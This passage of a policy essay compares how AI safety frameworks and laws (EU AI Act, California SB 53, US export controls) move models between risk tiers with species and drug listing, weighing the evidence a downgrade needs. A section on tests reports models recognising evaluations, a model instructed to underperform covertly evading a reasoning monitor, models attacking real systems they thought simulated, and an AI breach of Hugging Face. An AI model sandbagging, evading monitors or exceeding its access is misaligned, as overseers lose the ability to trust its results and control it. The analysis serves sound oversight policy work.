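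But by then, the consequences of crossing the threshold were less demanding. The 2025 policy had required a document on the risks of a misaligned model even at the lower research threshold. Version 3.4 ties the threshold to security projects, closer monitoring of AI development, and reports that an outsider reviews. Williams and Freund report that the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit a crossing, because the consequences were so demanding. Lighter requirements may well have made the company more candid, but they also mean that admitting a crossing triggers less protection.

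On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Nine months earlier it had dropped its promise to pause when necessary. Unless one of the two situations in version 3.4 applied, the pause was voluntary and Anthropic can end it without meeting any test set in advance.

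## What do governments' rules say about reclassifying a model?

Anthropic's policy has no procedure for contesting a model's tier, but the EU's AI Act does. The Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The stricter tier is for models "with systemic risk". Their providers must test them for large-scale dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers.

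### How a model enters the European tier

Under Article 51 of the European Union's *AI Act*, a model belongs in the stricter tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

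The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. The European Union's *Recital 112* explains that companies allocate computing power well before they train a model. A company that commits in January to a training run that will pass the 10²⁵ threshold in June therefore has to give notice in January.

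A provider can argue in the notification that its model doesn't belong in the stricter tier, but it must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company might make this case if it used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that turned out mediocre. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the stricter tier. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, confirms that the provider bears the burden of proof, so inconclusive evidence leaves it there even if the model has hardly been tested.

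Freshfields, another law firm, says the provider's arguments must show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. On that reading, a provider couldn't get a very capable model out of the tier by pointing to good safeguards. This is sensible, because users may find a way around safeguards, and the duty to maintain them comes partly from being in the tier.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, but it has to make the case for doing so because no presumption applies. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act*, the panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, and it must give its reasons. The Commission then applies criteria that include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users.

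### How a provider can ask for a downgrade

A provider may ask the Commission to reassess its model once six months have passed since the designation. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

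Anyone may petition to take a species off the US endangered species list, and the agency must respond by deadlines that a court will enforce. Article 52 of the EU AI Act lets only the provider request reassessment of a model and sets no deadline for an answer. A rival company or a university laboratory can't request reclassification in either direction, though it could send its evidence to the scientific panel, which might then issue an alert.

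The requirement to give new reasons stops providers from repeating the same argument twice a year, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the Commission had misread a test result, the provider would have no new reason to offer and would probably have to challenge the original decision in court. IUCN, by contrast, moves a wrongly classified species as soon as assessors have rechecked it.

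The right also has a gap, because it covers only models that the Commission has designated, not those that entered the tier through the compute presumption. A provider that tried to rebut the presumption and failed has no express right to try again later, even with much better evidence. The compute that went into a model never falls, so the model could stay in the tier for as long as it is on sale.

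The most likely new reason for downgrading a designated model is that other models have overtaken it. The European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. A model designated in 2026 may be far from the most advanced by 2028, but if it could help a novice grow a dangerous virus in 2026, it will still be able to in 2028. The Commission could then cite "equivalent impact" to refuse a downgrade, and it should be willing to do so.

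The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, appears to have left Article 52 unchanged. Providers submit their notifications and requests through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish the requests or its reasons for granting them. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether any provider has used these rights, and a model could disappear from the list without explanation. There has also been little time to build up a record, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and the provider of a model designated that day could not request reassessment until February 2027.

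### State laws on changing a framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, leaves developers to classify their own models. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which the California Department of Technology describes as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

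The company doesn't need anyone's approval to change its framework, and it can publish the justification after the change takes effect. But the law does make it riskier to ignore a rule and quietly drop it later, because California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A developer that can't keep a promise now has a legal reason to amend the framework first and explain the amendment publicly.

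A developer that moved one model to a lower tier without changing its framework would not have to justify the move, because this duty applies only to changes to the framework. OpenAI might also be able to loosen its 2025 framework without having to justify the change, depending on how much its separate document for complying with the new laws relies on that framework.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also required developers to review their safety protocols every year and publish any they materially modified. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it close to California's law, so a developer that follows California's rule on changes will probably have little more to do in New York. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares these two laws with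 a third in Illinois.

California may soon go further. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's model did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards itself, companies would have to submit to independent testing, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

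### The withdrawal and return of Anthropic's models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the government could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority, and that the order invoked none.

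Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, applying export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because a company that sells access online can't easily check each user's nationality. Both models returned on 1 July. In effect, the government upgraded two models and downgraded them again within 19 days, less time than the notice period DEA must give before a temporary order.

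The evidence for the upgrade remains unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the trigger was "apparently" a jailbreak report from Amazon, and objects that officials relied on no formal testing or agreed threshold. The reasons for the return are no clearer. The government reportedly did not finish its voluntary framework until early August, so the framework can't have supplied the test for either move. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who was allowed to see it.

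Officials may have ended the controls because Anthropic fixed the weakness, because they decided the report was exaggerated, or because customers complained. The next developer would learn something different from each reason. If a repair ended the controls, developers should fix jailbreaks quickly, but if officials changed their minds about the report, one outside complaint should not have been enough to remove a model.

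On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that had just watched Anthropic lose its products could hardly refuse. The Center concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. It is concerned that the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over another matter, and that without published reasons nobody can tell a safety measure from a reprisal.

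Officials have good reason to withhold the method of a jailbreak, since a full account would teach other people to use it. That doesn't justify withholding the criterion, or the fact that the model met it and later did not. OpenAI described how Astra broke into a browser but did not publish the attack itself. The Center wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. This would resemble the emergency powers over drugs and species, which come with published findings and an expiry date.

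### How compute thresholds go out of date

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was meant to identify frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, which California also counts, so a difference in counting doesn't explain the result. One reply points out that the statement doesn't rule out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more.

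Most of Anthropic's models from 2026 were therefore probably not "frontier models" under California law. The company is still covered, and must keep its framework, if it has trained or begun to train even one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But duties that apply to each new frontier model would not apply to its models below the threshold. The law would not apply at all to a rival that reached the frontier without ever passing 10²⁶.

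The threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more from the same computation. If efficiency tripled every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. After three years it would take 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. A legislature therefore can't leave a compute threshold unchanged for decades, as IUCN can with its population thresholds, because a population of 250 mature animals means much the same today as it did in 2001.

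Other critics fear that a fixed threshold will cover too many models. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the prediction that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This is compatible with Kaplan's figures. As computing gets cheaper, a startup may pass 10²⁵ with a model that is far behind the leaders' but more capable than anything they had when the number was chosen. Whether the law should cover that startup depends on whether the law is meant to watch the leading companies or to control dangerous abilities, and choosing a compute threshold doesn't settle that question.

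The two existing laws differ greatly in how easily anyone can correct the number.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Effect of passing it | the law presumes systemic risk | the model is a "frontier model" by definition |
| Can the developer rebut it? | yes, in the notification | no |
| Can officials add a model below it? | yes, by designation | no |
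| Who can change the number? | the Commission | the Legislature |

An earlier version of California's bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers replaced that power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, though it must still consider recent evidence. Even if the first report recommends a lower threshold, the Legislature would have to pass another law to adopt it.

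### Compute as a first screen

California's lawmakers told the department to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. Compute is also a single quantity, which leaves less to argue over than a threshold for "meaningful help to a novice". It does less well on verification. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models have typically been too high, so a regulator would need the company's own records.

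AI companies have begun to discuss another measure, pretraining loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It falls as models improve. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss measures what training achieved instead of what went into it, so more efficient pretraining doesn't make it outdated in the same way. But as Kaplan notes, it doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ widely in what they can do.

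The post by backslashN raises the possibility that smaller computing clusters, which nobody monitors, could be enough to build a dangerous model if developers can reach the frontier with fewer operations than expected. Lowering the compute threshold would catch some of these models, but it would also cover more of the companies Sacks wants to leave alone. The burden on those companies depends on what the threshold triggers. A startup that only has to notify a regulator would file a form and keep some records, but independent audits could cost a small company far more. In Europe, the Commission can correct mistakes in both directions, because it can designate a capable model that used little compute and exempt a weak one that used a lot, while California relies on the compute threshold alone.

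## How much evidence should a downgrade need?

IUCN requires a five-year wait before a species moves down a tier but none before it moves up, and some AI developers raise a model's tier as soon as they cannot rule out a danger. People usually defend such rules by arguing that a missed hazard does far more harm than a needless restriction. That is often true, but it doesn't by itself justify requiring more certainty to move an item down than to move it up.

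### Unequal stakes and the cost of moving

Suppose a regulator reviews an item at regular intervals. A real hazard in the loose tier costs 50 units of harm per review period, and a harmless item in the strict tier costs 1. If p is the probability that the item is hazardous, and the strict tier prevents all the harm, the loose tier has an expected cost of 50p and the strict tier an expected cost of 1 − p. The strict tier is the better choice when:

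50p > 1 − p, or p > 1/51, which is about 2 per cent

This result doesn't depend on which tier the item is in now. An item with a 3 per cent chance of being hazardous belongs in the strict tier whether or not it is already there, and an item with a 1 per cent chance belongs in the loose tier. The unequal stakes make the bar very low, but it is the same for upgrades and downgrades. If the possible harm is irreversible and the regulator raises the weight it gives that harm from 50 to 200, the bar falls to about 0.5 per cent in both directions.

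The bars for upgrading and downgrading differ once moving an item takes work, such as writing a rule or rebuilding a set of safeguards. If that work counts as a loss of 0.5, a move is worth making only when it saves more than 0.5. For an upgrade, this means 50p − (1 − p) must exceed 0.5. For a downgrade, (1 − p) − 50p must exceed 0.5.

| Cost of each move | Move up if the chance of hazard is above | Move down if it is below |
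|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3.9% | never |

If changing tiers carries a penalty of 0.5, an item with an estimated risk between 1.0 and 2.9 per cent stays in its current tier. This hysteresis is useful because an item whose estimated risk wavers around 2 per cent would otherwise change tiers at every review. If the penalty is 1, items can move up but not down. No evidence could justify a downgrade, because it would save at most 1 per period, and only if the item were certainly harmless.

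The ratchet appears because the calculation covers a single review period. The regulator pays for a move once, but the benefit lasts until the next move. If the item would stay in its new tier for ten periods, a cost of 1 comes to 0.1 per period, and the bars are 2.2 per cent for moving up and 1.8 per cent for moving down. An agency that compares this year's paperwork with this year's savings will therefore leave harmless items in strict tiers for years. It will also be slow to upgrade, since the same cost raises the bar for moving up from 2.0 to 3.9 per cent, so a regulator that mainly fears missed hazards should want moves to cost little.

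Regulators rarely state their stakes as numbers. The recovery team for the spectacled eider, a threatened sea duck that nests in Alaska, did so when it considered whether the bird could leave the list. *Assessing recovery of spectacled eiders using a Bayesian decision analysis* describes two "loss functions", which rate how bad it would be to protect the species too little or too much at each rate of population growth. The team made them symmetrical around zero growth, so wrongly delisting a shrinking population counted as being as bad as wrongly protecting one that was growing at the same speed. With equal stakes, the simple calculation above gives a threshold of 50 per cent instead of 2. Many conservationists would reject equal stakes for a species that might die out, but they can dispute the weights directly because the team wrote them down.

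### Rare recoveries

Even when the same risk threshold applies in both directions, a downgrade often needs more evidence than an upgrade. A species is usually listed because somebody found signs of danger, so its estimated risk starts well above the threshold.

Recovery is also uncommon. Fuller Lab's *A good problem to have* reports that by 2024, only about 1 in 1,000 of the species IUCN had assessed had moved down because their populations had genuinely improved. Between 2007 and 2024, moves down made up 15 per cent of genuine changes in category. The first figure includes species that were never threatened and so had no lower category to move to, and IUCN's waiting rule may lower both figures a little. The rarer recovery is, the more likely an apparent recovery is to be a mistake. Suppose 20 of 1,000 listed species have recovered, and surveys wrongly suggest recovery in 5 per cent of the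 other 980. The surveys will then show 49 false recoveries and at most 20 real ones.

### How often do counts put a species in the wrong category?

Research suggests that the 5 per cent in that example overstates how reliable the surveys are. Wilson, Kendall and Possingham (2011), in *Variability in Population Abundance and the Classification of Extinction Risk*, simulated animal populations that varied as much from year to year as real ones do. They then checked whether three statistical methods put each population in the right category under IUCN's thresholds for decline.

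| Method | Small declines that it missed | Declines that it falsely detected |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing just two counts | 5% | 50% |
| Fitting a trend to a series of counts (two methods) | 33–75% | at most 3–14% |

A small decline here means a fall of 30 to 50 per cent over 15 years, enough to make a species Vulnerable. The more careful methods produced few false alarms but missed between a third and three-quarters of these declines, so finding no significant decline in a series of counts is only weak evidence that a species is safe. All three methods also put too many populations in the worst group (declines of more than 80 per cent), so some species in the highest category probably don't belong there.

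Whether an insect species qualifies as threatened can depend on a one-year difference in the period measured. Richard Fox of the charity Butterfly Conservation and several colleagues applied the ten-year rule to British monitoring data. They found that 15 butterfly species qualified as threatened based on trends for 2002 to 2011. When they moved the period forward by one year, 29 did. In the most extreme case, a one-year shift cut the number of qualifying moths from 62 to 20. Insect populations fluctuate sharply, so a trend that begins in an unusually good year looks like a collapse.

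*Insect population trends and the IUCN Red List process* (2019) calls such classifications "unacceptably biased" and suggests using long-term trends, adjusted for how the species has done over the last decade. A reply, *Calculating population reductions of invertebrate species for IUCN Red List assessments* (2021), argues that this is unnecessary because IUCN's guidelines already give methods for populations that fluctuate strongly. Both papers accept that comparing only the start and end of a ten-year period is a poor method for these species.

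More data usually helps. d'Eon-Eggertson, Dulvy and Peterman (2014), in *Reliable Identification of Declining Populations in an Uncertain World*, ran 76-year simulations of sockeye salmon populations and tested 20 ways of telling whether a population was in long-term decline. Methods that used the whole record consistently did better than those that used only the last three generations (12 years for these salmon). The short-term methods also lost much more of their accuracy as natural variation increased. Ono, Langangen and Stenseth (2019), in *Improving risk assessments in conservation ecology*, found a similar pattern in 627 real population records, where the risk of a badly biased estimate was greater for shorter records and more variable populations.

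The choice of measure also matters. *Differences in estimates of extinction risk between occupancy and abundance data* compared counts of animals with records of which sites they occupied. The site records suggested that one species was in substantial decline during the first years of monitoring, while the counts showed that all of them were, with average falls of between 34 and 92 per cent. A pond that has lost most of its newts is still recorded as occupied, so site records can make a species look ready for a downgrade when it isn't.

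#### What a waiting period adds

A waiting period makes it less likely that random errors will cause a mistaken downgrade. Suppose a species still belongs in its old category, but each year there is a 20 per cent chance that noisy counts make it look safe. With no wait, one such year is enough to move it down. If the species has to look safe for five years in a row, and each year's error is independent of the others, the chance of a mistaken downgrade falls to 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

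The errors are not independent, because a ten-year trend calculated this year shares most of its data with last year's, and a run of good weather can lift numbers for several years. The chance of a wrong downgrade is therefore higher than 1 in 3,000. The wait still gives considerable protection against the problem Fox describes, because one freak year at the start of a trend drops out of the calculation before the wait ends.

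The wait also delays downgrades for species that have recovered. If a recovered species has a 20 per cent chance each year of looking endangered again, it has only a 33 per cent chance of getting through five years without a setback. Each setback restarts the five-year period, so the average wait would be about ten years. More accurate population counts would reduce both this delay and the number of false downgrades, while a longer waiting period would reduce false downgrades but increase the delay.

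The five-year wait can overlap with the time it takes to gather the data. COSEWIC, the committee that assesses wildlife in Canada, counts the five years from when the data show the species stopped meeting the criteria, which may be well before anyone reassesses it. For the Azores bullfinch, a bird whose population grew from 40 pairs to almost 1,000 individuals, assessors waited five years before moving it from Critically Endangered to Endangered in 2010, and another six before moving it to Vulnerable. SPNL's *Why is it controversial to declare a species less threatened?* describes the delay as a safety net against "knee-jerk reactions".

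Whether five years is the right length depends on how fast the population is growing. *Aiming Higher to Test a Bend in the Curve of Biodiversity Loss* simulated an index that combines many bird species. When numbers rose by 3 per cent, the test was very likely to show after one year that the decline had stopped. When they rose by 1 per cent, it took five years. The results for butterflies and moths were much less consistent. Data for a single species are noisier than a combined index, so a slow recovery could take longer than five years to confirm. *Global monitoring for biodiversity*, which used about 30,000 population trends, likewise found that present uncertainty would make recoveries harder to detect.

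### What does a clean test show about an AI model?

A test can miss a model's dangerous ability for reasons similar to those that make a biological survey miss a population's decline. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has the ability. The test catches 80 per cent of the models that have it and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that don't.

Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the ability, and the test misses 60 of them. Of the 700 that don't have it, 665 get a clean result. So 60 of the 725 models with clean results, or 8.3 per cent, are dangerous. That is far better than 30 per cent but still about four times the 2 per cent bar, so given the stakes above, the model should stay in the strict tier.

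A second clean result brings the chance down to 1.9 per cent, just under the bar, and a third to 0.4 per cent. But these figures assume that the tests fail independently, so a dangerous model missed by one test is as likely as any other dangerous model to be caught by the next. That assumption would be false if half of the 60 missed models shared something that hid their ability from every test of this kind, or if all the tests were so alike that they always gave the same result.

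| Clean results in a row | Tests fail independently | Half the missed models escape every test | Tests always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |

In the middle column, extra tests help little after three clean results, because nearly all the remaining dangerous models are ones that no test of this kind can detect. A hundred more such tests would not bring the figure below 2 per cent. With these numbers, repeated testing can justify a downgrade only if the tests are unable to detect no more than about one dangerous model in thirty.

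A positive result is much more informative than a clean one. Of the 275 models that the first test flags, 240 have the ability, so a single positive result raises the chance that a model has it from 30 to 87 per cent. A developer that upgraded a model on that basis and later wanted to move it down would need four independent clean results to bring the chance below 2 per cent, even though the standard is the same in both directions.

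### Why tests of a model may fail together

Several tests can fail for the same ordinary reason. For example, safety training makes models refuse dangerous questions, and refusals are marked as wrong. On one biology test, built by OpenAI and outside experts, GPT-6 Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, below the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score was 90 per cent. The model's true ability lies somewhere between the two scores. Someone who looked only at the raw score would have concluded that the model was below the warning level, and every other test on which the model refuses to answer would have the same flaw.

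Testers can also fail to get a model's best work. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. But the number of attempts can matter a great deal. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long hacking challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent, so a tester who tried each challenge only once would have seen about six successes. Tests can also be too short. Astra's first browser break-in took 29 hours, so a one-day trial would have missed it.

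OpenAI also says that further prompting, additional training, longer runs and new supporting software could later bring out abilities its tests did not reveal. A downgrade has to hold for as long as the model is in use, so the developer must judge what the model could do with future tools. If anyone can download the model, the developer must also allow for users who train it further on dangerous material.

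#### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can itself respond to being assessed, whereas a drug acts on the body in the same way whether or not it is in a trial, and whales don't hide because of a survey. The people who supply evidence about drugs and species may still slant it, which is why EPA makes a factory's testers sign for their results.

OpenAI looked for signs of this by replaying more than 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had once given to AI models. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 2.8 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76 per cent when several models did the tasks originally. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found a much higher rate in its own artificial scenarios, where Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples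 when it reasoned at its greatest length. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had only three days.

These figures count only what a model writes down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated that Astra's time horizon on mathematics problems is 31 minutes when it writes out no reasoning, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that the estimate may be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. If the estimate is even roughly right, Astra has more capacity to notice a test without showing any sign of it in its written reasoning.

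Test awareness is a bigger problem for tests of whether a model will misbehave than for tests of what it can do. It directly undermines a clean result in the first kind of test, because the model may act well only when it thinks somebody is checking. A model may also act worse if it thinks a situation isn't real. The UK institute pointed to earlier incidents in which other companies' models attacked real systems after wrongly stating that parts of their surroundings were simulated. Most tiers depend on what a model can do, and awareness affects those tests only if the model then holds back.

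When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning identified fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate errors. The monitor identified nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI's system card for Astra concludes that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

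This shows an ability rather than an inclination, since Astra was following instructions. When OpenAI told the model to do badly and mentioned the monitor, but didn't ask it to hide anything, the monitor worked about as well as before. Some evidence also suggests that awareness of being tested had little effect on OpenAI's own results. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57 per cent fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced awareness of a test. If Astra had behaved well only because it noticed the tests, removing those tasks should have narrowed the gap.

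At present, it is most likely that most clean results on ability tests reflect what the models can do, but that developers can't prove it. That would be good enough for a low-stakes decision. The middle column of the table shows that, with a bar of 2 per cent, a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous model would hold back on every test is enough to block a downgrade.

### The case against too much caution

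A regulator that applies a 2 per cent bar will restrict many harmless items. Of every 100 items with a 3 per cent chance of being hazardous, 97 are safe, and people lose the full use of those 97. As d'Eon-Eggertson and colleagues point out, biologists who wrongly classify a population as declining divert limited funds from others in more danger. Similarly, the time an AI developer's security staff spend guarding a harmless model is time they can't spend on a dangerous one.

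The bar also depends entirely on the 50 to 1 ratio, which nobody has measured. If strict safeguards on a model block useful medical research or keep security workers from fixing software, a needless restriction might do 5 units of harm instead of 1. The bar then rises to 1/11, or 9.1 per cent, and one clean test is enough for a downgrade because it leaves an 8.3 per cent chance of the hazard. The bar is the same if the restriction does 1 unit of harm but the hazard would do only 10, perhaps because attackers could get nearly the same help elsewhere. People who disagree about downgrading a model may therefore agree about the evidence and differ only about how much harm each mistake would do.

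Regulators can also be cautious twice for the same reason. The low bar already allows for a missed hazard being much worse than a needless restriction. If they also choose the most pessimistic estimate of the risk, as the fisheries service did with right whales, they are being stricter than the difference in harm justifies. OpenAI's practice of treating refusals as correct answers gives an upper limit on a model's capability, which is sensible for deciding whether the model needs a closer look. For a downgrade, the developer needs a best estimate, which it could get by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

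These arguments support estimating consequences and probabilities carefully, but they don't make correlated tests more informative. If restrictions are burdensome, the regulator can openly accept a higher chance of error. It still shouldn't treat five similar tests as five separate pieces of evidence.

### Evidence that could support a downgrade

The most convincing evidence would be a flaw in the finding that led to the upgrade. OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated Astra's perfect score on one hacking test, though it had much other evidence for the upgrade. If a model had entered a tier because of one such score alone, and it did badly on problems it could not have seen, the reason for the upgrade would largely disappear. The estimate would return to roughly where it stood before the first test, and the developer would need fewer clean results to bring it below the threshold.

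Evidence about the danger itself is also valuable because it may not depend on the model's cooperation. OpenAI puts Astra in its High tier for biology as a precaution and says that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people could change this. If novices failed to complete the work even with a human expert advising them, that would suggest they lack practical skill that no model's advice could replace. A trial in which novices fail with the model's advice is weaker evidence, because the model might have given poor advice on purpose or a later version might do better. These studies are slow, as Anthropic found when newer models overtook its laboratory trial, but delay matters less for a downgrade than for a release because the old model stays under strict safeguards in the meantime.

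A model's failure at a simpler task can also be strong evidence for a downgrade, provided the testers have tried hard to make it succeed. They would use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, give it good tools and many attempts, and train a copy on the task itself. If the copy still can't do a basic step that the dangerous activity requires, poor prompting and refusals no longer explain the failure. Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out, but it would have to persist through training that rewards success.

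Several clean results are stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. Testers can make a test hard to recognise by building it from real work. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, a judge asked to pick the genuine record from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also calls for ways of auditing a model "beyond examining the model's chain of thought", meaning its written reasoning. Monitoring the model's internal activity is one candidate and could reveal deliberate underperformance that the written reasoning leaves out. OpenAI was still investigating such methods in September 2026.

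A record of safe use is weaker evidence than it seems. If nobody has misused a model during two years under strict safeguards, the safeguards may be the reason. The courts raised the same problem about Yellowstone's grizzlies, whose numbers had grown while the law protected them. The record is stronger evidence if the developer knows how often people tried to misuse the model and what they obtained when a safeguard failed. If attackers repeatedly got past the filters and the model's answers were still useless to them, that would be evidence about the model itself.

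## What rules should govern upgrades and downgrades of a model's tier?

Published safety frameworks explain when a model needs stronger safeguards in much more detail than when it may lose them. Drug, species and waste law can fill part of the gap. Rules below that draw on a published proposal or an existing practice come with a source. The others are inferences from those older laws. A company could adopt most of them voluntarily but could drop them just as easily.

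### Raising a tier

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made provisional upgrades, and developers could add a deadline to them, as in drug law. The developer would apply the stricter safeguards at once and then have, say, 180 days to publish a final finding. Anthropic set no such deadline for Claude Opus 4.

A temporary drug order lapses if DEA doesn't finish the full procedure. Copying that rule for AI would be a mistake, because the developer holds the evidence and could get a looser tier just by waiting. An unfinished assessment should leave the model in the stricter tier. But then a company that is content with the stricter tier has little reason to finish, and some questions, like the one behind Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology, can't be settled in 180 days. Forcing a verdict on those would produce a guess. A finding of "unresolved" would be better, provided the developer publishes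 its evidence and states what result would settle the question, so that anyone who later asks for a downgrade has something to compare the new evidence with.

Starting a review should take much less evidence than finishing one, as with petitions to list a species. Similarly, a sample framework from METR (2025) sets trigger points for both lighter and fuller evaluations, and METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* starts with preliminary tests that take little effort. A surprising score, a serious incident or a credible outside report could open a review. Before it closed, testers would have to make a proper effort to bring out the model's abilities, and someone would have to weigh all the results together. Finishing a review would therefore require a more thorough examination, but not near-certainty about the danger. Even a small chance of a hazard can justify an upgrade if missing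 it would be far worse than restricting the model needlessly.

Too many reviews would leave staff too little time to do them well. Anthropic found that its original three-month testing interval led teams to prioritise frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. A low bar for opening reviews will work only if the first stage takes no more than a few days and most reviews end there.

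Every move should also come with a published reason, like the codes that IUCN assessors record. The most useful distinction for these reasons to make is whether the model or the threshold changed. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's threshold definitions changed from simple statements to more specific ones. When a developer rewrites a threshold, it could test its current models against both the old and the new wording and publish both results. Readers can't tell from a result under the new wording alone whether the same model would have crossed the old threshold.

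The developer would choose which reason to give for moving its own model, and it might connect the model to new tools in the same month that it rewrites the threshold. Publishing the results under both the old and new wording helps, because readers can compare them whatever reason the developer gives. This helps less when the old wording was too vague to test, which is often why a developer rewrites it.

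### Lowering a tier

A species in CITES Appendix I must spend time in Appendix II before members can lift all of the treaty's controls on its trade. A model could likewise move down one tier at a time, with six months of monitoring after each step and an automatic return to the stricter tier if a predefined trigger occurs. Each small, monitored step would show what happens with fewer safeguards, which can't be observed while the model stays in the strict tier.

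OpenAI has only two tiers, so its steps would have to be smaller, such as loosening one safeguard or admitting one group of users. It already widens access in stages, as with Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions.

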